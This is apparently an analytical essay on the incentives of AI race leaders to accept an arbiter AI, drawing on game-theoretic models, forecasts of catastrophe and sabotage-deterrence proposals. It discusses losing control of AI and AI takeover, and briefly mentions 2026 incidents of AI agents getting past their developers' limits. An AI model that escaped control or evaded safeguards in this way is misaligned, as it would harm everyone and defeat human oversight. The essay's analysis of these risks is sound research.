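### Rank and security

Growth can't let more than one actor be first. If the leader wants to be ahead of everyone else, or to rule them, an arbiter that protects the others takes away part of what it was racing for. Suppose supremacy accounts for 20% of the value of winning, and no share under the agreement can replace it. The minimum share a satiable leader would accept then rises from 12% to 21%. If supremacy accounts for more than 30%, a leader with a 70% chance of winning will refuse every offer. Goldstein and Salib's "only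 cost" could therefore determine whether the leader consents, even if the leader loses nothing by sharing the technology itself.

Abundance may ease some rivalry over status. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* notes that people could keep large differences in wealth while everyone enjoyed a high standard of living. An arbiter could protect such differences, and the leader might care more about remaining the richest party than about being able to conquer the others. Drexler conceded that the desire for power over other people remains a problem.

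If an arbiter reliably prevents attacks, each side can be safe without being stronger than the other. Without one, security looks like a relative good, because a rival's army is threatening in proportion to its strength. A leader that wants supremacy only to be safe could therefore get what it wants from an arbiter it trusts. Drexler argued that defence could be stable even when resources are unequal, but left the details for later work.

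Some parties may hold values that psychologists call sacred, meaning that they won't trade them for ordinary benefits. Tomasik points to research suggesting that offering people money to give up a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise, and that this can happen even with modern issues such as Iran's nuclear programme. People are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another. If a government saw technological leadership as part of its national dignity, a promise of more galaxies might insult it. Public recognition of its status, or a similar sacrifice by its rival, might work better.

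### What do states, companies and rulers want?

The evidence on whether real leaders' wants can be satisfied is indirect. For states, the answer depends on whether they seek supremacy for its own sake or because they fear a rival's. A government that cared mainly about its citizens' living standards could be almost fully satisfied, because a much larger economy could cheaply provide for everyone. But Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes the United States and China as competing for an advantage that rivals could not match, which makes winning highly desirable and losing an existential risk. Either fear or ambition could drive this competition, and we can't tell which from how much a state spends on AI. A state driven by fear has good reason to accept an arbiter, but one driven by ambition may not.

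History gives some reason to expect that ambition or fear would outlast scarcity. Drexler suggests that war began largely as competition for land, but that religion, grievance and security became causes in their own right. He thinks the effects of competing for resources would persist even if the competition ended.

Companies have no personal needs, but their shareholders do. An investor with many holdings has little reason to be cautious about any one of them, and may want each company to maximise its expected profit. A leading company run this way would have nearly linear utility and would ask for close to 70%. But the same investor might also own part of the rival, and so would lose little if the leader shared with it. A founder with a controlling stake could have very different priorities.

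Bostrom and colleagues think most individuals' desire for power levels off quickly. They expect most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of having none. This is plausible, but they offer no data, and people who have spent decades competing to run a country or a large company are unlikely to be typical.

Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. Such a low rate of giving doesn't show that billionaires have linear wants, because someone with more money than they could ever use might not bother to give it away.

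A better test is whether people who already have enough will risk a sure fortune for a larger one. Tomasik mentions that Groupon, an American discount company, turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Its owners may have thought the offer too low or wanted to keep control, but people who cared only about a comfortable life would have sold. One refusal is weak evidence about founders in general, but it shows that people can refuse an offer far beyond their personal needs, and the leader of an AI race would give up much more by consenting.

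## How does the risk of losing control of AI change the leader's choice?

Even a leader that wants everything gains nothing by winning a race if it then loses control of its AI. An AI that nobody could stop would harm the winner along with everyone else, whereas a rival's victory harms only the loser. This risk makes winning less valuable and so lowers the minimum share the leader would accept.

In the running example, the leader has a 70% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If racing also carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, the leader's chance of surviving and winning the race is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A risk-neutral leader's minimum share falls from 70% to 49%, and the square-root leader's falls from 49% to 24%. The rival's minimum falls too. If both parties are risk-neutral, their minimum shares add up to 70% instead of 100%, which leaves 30% to divide.

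The risk of losing control of AI also lowers the share demanded by a leader that already thinks of the future as its own. That leader demanded at least 91% when racing carried a 30% chance of losing everything. The added risk raises that chance to 51%, and the leader would then accept 74%.

These figures treat catastrophe as no worse than defeat. Suppose instead that the leader values total victory at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −1. Racing is then worth 0.49 − 0.3 = 0.19, so a risk-neutral leader would accept a share of 19%.

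### Would the arbiter be any safer?

In the example so far, the agreement removes the danger completely. A real agreement might not, because the arbiter would itself be a very powerful AI and its builders could lose control of it. That possibility lowers q, the chance that the arbiter works as agreed. With a 10% chance of losing control of it, and no other way for it to fail, the risk-neutral leader in the example needs 54%. If the chance is 30%, the same as in the race, the two risks cancel and the leader needs 70% again. However terrible the leader thinks a catastrophe would be, the danger gives it a reason to sign only if the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely.

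Building the arbiter jointly may somewhat reduce the risk of losing control. The builders would have no competitor to beat, so they could test the system for longer, and each side would have a reason to look for faults in the other's work. But the arbiter must be strong enough that no party can overcome it, so a design mistake would be unusually hard to correct. If the parties rushed to build it to prevent a race, they would also run many of the risks of racing.

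The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much coordination might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule limits how much computing power each spends on making its AI more capable. The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, or from 25% to 3.8% in a less pessimistic version of the model.

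An arbiter could enforce such a rule. If it did so perfectly, a risk-neutral leader with a 70% chance of winning would need 19% in the first case and 55% in the second. These are scenario figures, and they assume that safety research makes later systems safer while capabilities work is on hold. If the research yielded nothing, slowing down would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer.

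The leader can't get most of this benefit by slowing down alone. When one laboratory in Gan's more dangerous case slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

The laboratories race because each counts only part of the danger it creates but gets the full benefit of finishing early. Gan measures this danger by adding up the hazard, the rate at which catastrophe would strike, over the months of development. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by 0.083, while the three deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from each laboratory's hope of taking the commercial prize from the others. Better safety research reduces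 the danger, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain in most of Gan's calculations.

Countries have a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) found that some domestic safety rules can lower the risk from the leading country's AI while raising the risk to the world. These rules slow the leader late in development, when a racing rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Both countries gain if both pause, but they can also keep racing because neither wants to stop alone.

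### When does danger alone slow a race?

If the danger is great enough, competitors may hold back without any agreement. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when this happens. They studied pacing, which means holding AI capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several AI companies supported pacing in September 2026. In earlier models, such as the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, competitors chose their level of caution once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other. They wrote about firms seeking profit, but thought the results might also apply to the United States and China.

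Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is its starting level plus all its progress since. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 that the firms can't affect.

There is no danger unless the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face the same risk of disaster, which rises or stays level as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't end the danger immediately, because an AI already above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

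Before any disaster, a firm with capability A<sub>i</sub> and a rival with capability A<sub>j</sub> earns profits at the rate

e<sup>αA<sub>i</sub> − βA<sub>j</sub></sup>

A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise if they advance together. Development has no direct cost, and the firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

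Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at g(α−β) and they face no danger. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α−β))

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α−β, but the hazard may rise as they leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, λ<sub>eff</sub>, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Racing is therefore worth

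R = 1/(r − (α−β) + λ<sub>eff</sub>)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The *r* on each side cancels, which leaves

λ<sub>eff</sub> ≥ (1−g)(α−β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth both firms get by racing, so joint pacing is better when the danger outweighs that growth.

In one of the paper's worked examples, restated here in annual rates, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 20 percentage points to its annual profit growth, and its rival's subtracts 10. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Profits then grow 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both slow to the pace of safety. Racing and pacing are equally good if the effective hazard is 5% a year. At 9%, pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profits, and racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.4 years.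 The rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real hazard.

### Preferring to pace and actually pacing

Both firms may prefer joint pacing and still race. To predict what they will do, Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up half of its own 20 points of growth, or 10 points, while the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profits. If both slowed, the leader would lose only 5 points. Slowing alone is worthwhile only when the effective hazard exceeds (1−g)α, which is 10% a year in the example.

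| Effective hazard per year | What both firms prefer from a level start | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Joint racing | Racing only |
| Between 5% and 10% | Joint pacing | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Joint pacing | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, a firm does better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, a simple threat can sustain pacing: both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. A higher hazard, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances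 almost as fast as AI can.

A firm already ahead faces a harder choice. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader decides when to let that happen. A leader at the threshold may advance only as fast as safety does while its lead shrinks. A leader above the threshold may pause immediately or race a little further first. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and prolong its exposure to danger. At any given distance above the threshold, a larger lead never makes the leader more willing to pause.

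Suppose the leader is at the threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival, and the effective hazard is 9% a year. If both firms race, the leader's future is worth 3.45 years of its current profits. If the leader paces and the rival starts pacing too once it draws level, that value rises to 3.70. But if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume the race, the value falls to 3.40. The leader has to give up its lead before it learns which the rival will do.

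### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, and assumed that a rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival responds. If both then race at full speed, the rival never closes the gap.

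Pacing can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the same growth rates, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, pacing remains viable with a delay of up to about six years at a 9% hazard, but only about ten and a half months at 6%. Below 5% it fails however short the delay, and above 10% it remains viable with any delay. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

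Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Firms could, for example, admit outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### Where would an enforcer help?

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss an arbiter, but their results suggest when one would be useful. If both firms know that the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they don't need an arbiter to make them slow down, because each would do so even if the other didn't. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, two evenly matched firms would both lose by accepting an arbiter that made them slow down. A leader in that position might still want an arbiter as insurance against defeat. The model leaves out that risk, since neither firm in it can ever eliminate the other.

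An enforcer could do the most for safety in the middle range, where both firms would rather pace but each needs to be confident that the other will. Inspectors might be enough if they could reveal a breach quickly, since the threat of a renewed race would deter cheating. An arbiter would add more when detection is too slow for that threat to work.

An enforcer could also protect the leader's position. In the last example, it could make both firms pace from the beginning, so that the leader keeps its one-year advantage. The leader's future would then be worth 4 years of its current profits instead of 3.70. The follower would rather catch up first, but it would still get 4 years of its own smaller profits, compared with 3.45 from racing. Both firms therefore prefer this deal to a race. The leader has a reason to want an enforcer even when pacing would last without one, because the enforcer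 lets the leader slow down without losing its lead.

### Is racing in nobody's interest?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They begin with what they take to be the view of people who favour racing, that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change the payoffs in three steps. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the same. They intend the numbers mainly to rank the outcomes.

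| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

First, the risk of losing control makes speed dangerous. If racing doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests to detect danger, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Some dangers require new laws or agreements between governments, which take time however good the technology is.

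The second change reflects doubt about how much a lead is worth, since a slightly better AI may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a rival that falls behind might steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. The third change reflects what countries could gain from joint safety research, common standards and lower tension.

The final row is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country does best if both hold back, but if one races, the other should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

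This supports a weaker conclusion than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, both choices score 3, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Only the benefits of cooperation make restraint the better choice, and a country can count on those only if it can count on its rival to cooperate. An arbiter is meant to remove that doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list misuse of AI by whoever controls it as a danger. That gives everyone else a reason to oppose a race, but a leader that trusts itself won't see it as a drawback of winning.

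People who rate the danger low can accept this reasoning and reject the first change to the payoffs. Their best argument is that slowing down may improve safety little. Safety researchers need advanced AI systems to study and may need their help, so a slower race could delay safety research as much as the danger. It would also postpone medical cures and economic growth, and it might let an authoritarian rival win. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this, since only racing is stable when the hazard is low.

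However, this is a better argument against slowing down alone than against an arbiter. Even in the first row, both countries prefer holding back together (3 each) to racing together (2 each). The row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to break an agreement that would benefit both, so enforcement is especially useful. To justify refusing an arbiter, the leader would instead have to argue that it expects to win, which the table can't represent because it gives both countries the same payoffs.

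### How likely is a catastrophe?

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of experts and skilled forecasters on the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 10% if AI progresses rapidly, meaning that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030.

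The difference of eight points doesn't measure how much safer an arbiter would make a leader. The two scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes by 2030, and experts could expect the rapid scenario even if countries cooperated. The question also leaves out losses of control that kill fewer people but still leave humans unable to decide their future.

An older survey had a similar result. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome like human extinction was 5%, or 10% on one version of the question. Critics thought this too high, and Scientific American published an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

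Other estimates are much higher. The 25% in Gan's less pessimistic case is Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project and applies to development at full speed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99% or more, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

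The table applies these estimates to a leader with a 70% chance of winning and assumes that the agreement removes the danger completely. The last column is for a leader that thinks catastrophe is as bad as total victory is good.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Risk-neutral leader's minimum | Square-root leader's minimum | Risk-neutral leader's minimum if catastrophe is worse than defeat |
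|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| 5% | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% | 53% |
| 25% | 53% | 28% | 28% |
| 75% | 18% | 3% | Nothing |

If the risk of losing control is 5% to 10%, the range of the surveys' medians, it lowers the minimum a risk-neutral leader would accept by at most seven points, provided the leader thinks catastrophe is no worse than defeat. Such a leader would probably not sign for safety alone. The risk matters much more to a leader that believes the higher estimates or fears catastrophe far more than losing.

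The two sides can reach a deal even if they disagree about the danger. If a risk-neutral leader estimates the risk of losing control at 30% and a risk-neutral rival estimates it at 5%, the smallest shares they would accept are 49% and 29%, which leaves more than a fifth of the total to divide. But the more worried side can be pushed into accepting less, because it expects to lose more if the talks fail. A leader that publicly warns that the race is dangerous may therefore weaken its own bargaining position.

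Some of the strongest warnings came after the 2026 survey closed. In September, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In a survey reported in November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

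The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got past their developers' limits, give these warnings some support because they show that safeguards can fail in practice. But the incidents are weak evidence about how often a failure would be irreversible, since the developers could still investigate and respond.

A serious but limited AI accident might make a leader more willing to accept an arbiter, but if governments responded with effective rules of their own, the leader would also have less to fear from racing. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse happened.

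## Can rivals make dominance too dangerous to pursue?

A leader that trusts its own AI still has to worry about its rivals. A rival that expects the leader to dominate it may decide to strike first, by hacking the leader's models, damaging its data centres or starting a war.

In the running example, the leader has a 70% chance of winning the race and the rival has 30%. Suppose the rival can attack the leader's data centres. A successful attack would even the odds, but there is a one-in-five chance that it starts a war that ruins both countries. By attacking, the rival raises its chance of winning from 30% to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the leader's chance falls from 70% to 40%. A larger lead makes the rival more reckless. If the leader had a 95% chance of winning, the rival would improve its prospects by attacking even if the attack had an 85% chance of ruining both. (A rival that fears war more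 than defeat would be more careful.)

The table shows the smallest shares that two risk-neutral parties would accept from a perfect arbiter under different threats.

| What happens if the race continues | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival does nothing | 70% | 30% | Nothing |
| The rival evens the odds by sabotage, with no risk of war | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
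| The rival evens the odds by an attack with a 20% risk of ruining both | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Each side sabotages the other, leaving a 10% chance that anyone wins | 7% | 3% | 90% |

If sabotage only makes the two sides' odds of winning more even, the rival can demand a larger share, but the two sides have no more reason to agree than before. They both gain from a deal only when conflict would destroy or block something they could otherwise share, like the $20 that each of Fearon's players pays to fight.

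### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US try to reach artificial general intelligence first, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to this kind of proposal by accepting its assumptions and working out what else they imply.

The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That advantage would require AI to improve in a sudden jump, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and to be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The case also depends on governments knowing this and acting rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if all these conditions hold, a state that races must get past three dangers.

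The first danger is war. If an American project threatened to make China's or Russia's nuclear weapons useless, either country might prefer a limited attack to permanent insecurity. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing countries regularly turned to direct military conflict. Secrecy is unlikely to protect the leader, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A rival will keep pace if its spies can steal the leader's work, and will have more reason to attack if they can't. It might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

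The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, and a sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop safeguards.

Finally, the few people who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics.

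How much this last danger matters to the leader depends on who decides. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of ruinous war, then a 10% chance of losing control, and then a 20% chance that the winner's democracy collapses. A risk-neutral voter who thinks each outcome is as bad as defeat would accept a 40% share. A president who expects to be in charge after the collapse would ignore the third danger and insist on at least 50%.

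### Is it really a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would race only out of fear that the other will. In their table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Given these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that even far from perfect inspections could keep both countries from racing.

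But these payoffs are assumed, and the conclusion depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If it is 9, each country must be at least 50% confident that the other won't race before holding back makes sense. If it is more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough.

A country pursuing superintelligence without a competitor would still risk an attack and a coup, but it could take more time over safety and so would be less likely to lose control of the AI than if it were racing a rival. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want only security. They argue that if China didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race. That is true of a leader driven by fear, but an ambitious leader would see a chance to gain dominance unopposed.

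Even a leader that only wants to be safe may choose to race. In one example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it instead, which ends in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. It would hold back only if something reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

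Katzke and Futerman therefore show that a race is avoidable if both sides mainly want security and the dangers of racing alone are large, but they don't show that these conditions hold. If the conditions do hold, good inspections might be enough. If racing alone is still tempting, the parties need enforcement as well. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. An arbiter AI would be an attempt to change those payoffs, because it would make racing alone nearly impossible.

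### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that a rival's urge to attack could be made a source of stability. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

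Rivals might deter each other from pursuing dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this standoff as a possible default and cites two precedents, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. According to the paper, the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's work.

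MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion, in which AI systems automate AI research, might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most projections give it months or years, and that a threshold need not be precise to deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where the line is. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a company could move from AI-assisted research to fully automated research gradually and in private.

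The leader could also protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be hard to do quickly, because the largest are too big and produce too much heat to bury easily, and because their chips depend on fragile supply chains. Protecting everything would also take time and money that the leader needs for the race. Partial protection could be more dangerous than none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a leader blocked hacking and covert sabotage, its rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that saw the defences going up might also strike before the leader finished them.

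Even a believable threat may not stop the leader. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If sabotage would succeed half the time, the leader in the running example still has a 35% chance of winning if it keeps racing and none if it stops. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats would be useful even against a determined leader, since they would force it to spend on defences and discourage the most dangerous methods. Those effects may slow the leader, but they don't give it a reason to stop. An arbiter could provide one, because a risk-neutral leader facing this threat would accept any guaranteed share above 35%.

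Some objections rest on the comparison with nuclear weapons. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could retaliate reliably or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither problem matters much, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. Sabotage can do that even if nobody knows who was responsible.

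Hendrycks and Khoja have a weaker answer to the danger of escalation. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state might attack too early because it has poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation and better inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway. But they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make mistaken attacks easier to justify.

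### Making the leader vulnerable on purpose

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China make themselves vulnerable to each other, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Each could also build its new data centres in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other could destroy them without bloodshed.

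The purpose is to make the deal reversible. While the two countries hold back their software, they keep making chips, so a later race would be much faster. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, estimates that an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040.

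The deal is more attractive to the leader because it can be reversed. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Each would also keep chips in storage beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the two countries destroyed all the chips outside storage, the United States would have ten times as much computing power as China instead of less than twice as much. It could therefore accept the deal and still recover its old lead in hardware if the deal failed, though not its lead in knowledge, because the deal makes all AI research public.

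The same figures give China a reason not to carry out its threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return and fall far behind. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop each side from enforcing the deal. Forethought thinks neither government would be likely to follow through, and notes that a delay of even a few days could be fatal.

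A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within China's reach but not America's. The United States would then have to rely on China to stop a European breach, and could do nothing if China and Europe broke the deal together. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centres, although both countries have their own interests and would bargain over them.

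Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. At one point in the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese method for letting AI learn on the job, while Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China agrees to a mutual ban. Radar can detect a missile launch, but to learn whether an AI project had become dangerous, governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on chips might start the destruction to gain an advantage.

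One of the plan's creators replied to that critique that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. Larsen acknowledged in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that a version that mainly limited computing power would be easier to enforce. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project gives something like its plan a 5–20% chance.

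### From deterrence to an arbiter

Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, countries could make the threat believable by letting highly reliable AI systems destroy a cheater's data centres without human approval. If the two countries built and controlled those systems together, they would have a simple arbiter AI. It would reliably carry out the threat, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. A more capable arbiter could stop a single training run instead of destroying data centres, and settle disputes by rules both governments had accepted in advance.

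The AI Futures Project also expects deterrence to give way to something like an arbiter. In *Introducing Plan A*, people hand certain powers to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems share human aims. Human leaders, elected or not, still make ordinary policy, but the AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Until then, the deal depends on the threat of destruction.

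Whether a threat of sabotage makes the leader want an arbiter depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. If it would probably fail, the leader can ignore the threat and keep racing. If it would almost certainly succeed, the leader gains so little by racing that it would accept a very small share, 7% in the table. But then it may not need an arbiter, because deterrence already protects it from its rival. A government content with its present position could live with the standoff, but one that wants the wealth and medical cures superintelligence could bring has a reason to want an arbiter. The arbiter could let both countries build superintelligence without fear of attack.

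Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead states towards enforceable agreements. The case for an arbiter is strongest when threats are dangerous but unreliable, because the leader can't count on winning and both sides risk war. This argument applies more to governments than to companies. A company can't openly bomb a competitor, and if its own project provoked a foreign attack, other people would suffer most of the harm. A leading company might therefore keep racing when its government would rather make a deal.

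An arbiter that satisfied both the leader and its main rival could still alarm everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Such a country could see a powerful system under joint American and Chinese control as a shared bid for dominance. The United States and China might have to guarantee that country a share too, which would leave less for the leader.

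## What changes when nobody knows who is ahead?

In the example so far, both sides agree that the leader has a 70% chance of winning. Real governments and companies would have to guess. If they make the same guess, their shared uncertainty gives them a reason to sign. If each guesses in its own favour, there may be no terms that both will accept.

Shared uncertainty makes an agreement work like insurance, which people buy before they know whether their house will burn down. Bostrom and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Similarly, nobody knows who will build advanced AI, or when or where. Since most parties are risk-averse, most would benefit from a scheme that shared some of the gains. Bostrom's advice to start collaborating early, summarised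 in *Superintelligence 28*, rests on the same reasoning.

In an example from Forethought, the United States and China have equal chances of winning a race that would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with one. If each values every tenfold increase equally, racing is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. This assumes both are very cautious, but even if they valued resources by their square root, racing would be worth only about 2,550 guaranteed units to each, roughly half as much as the even split.

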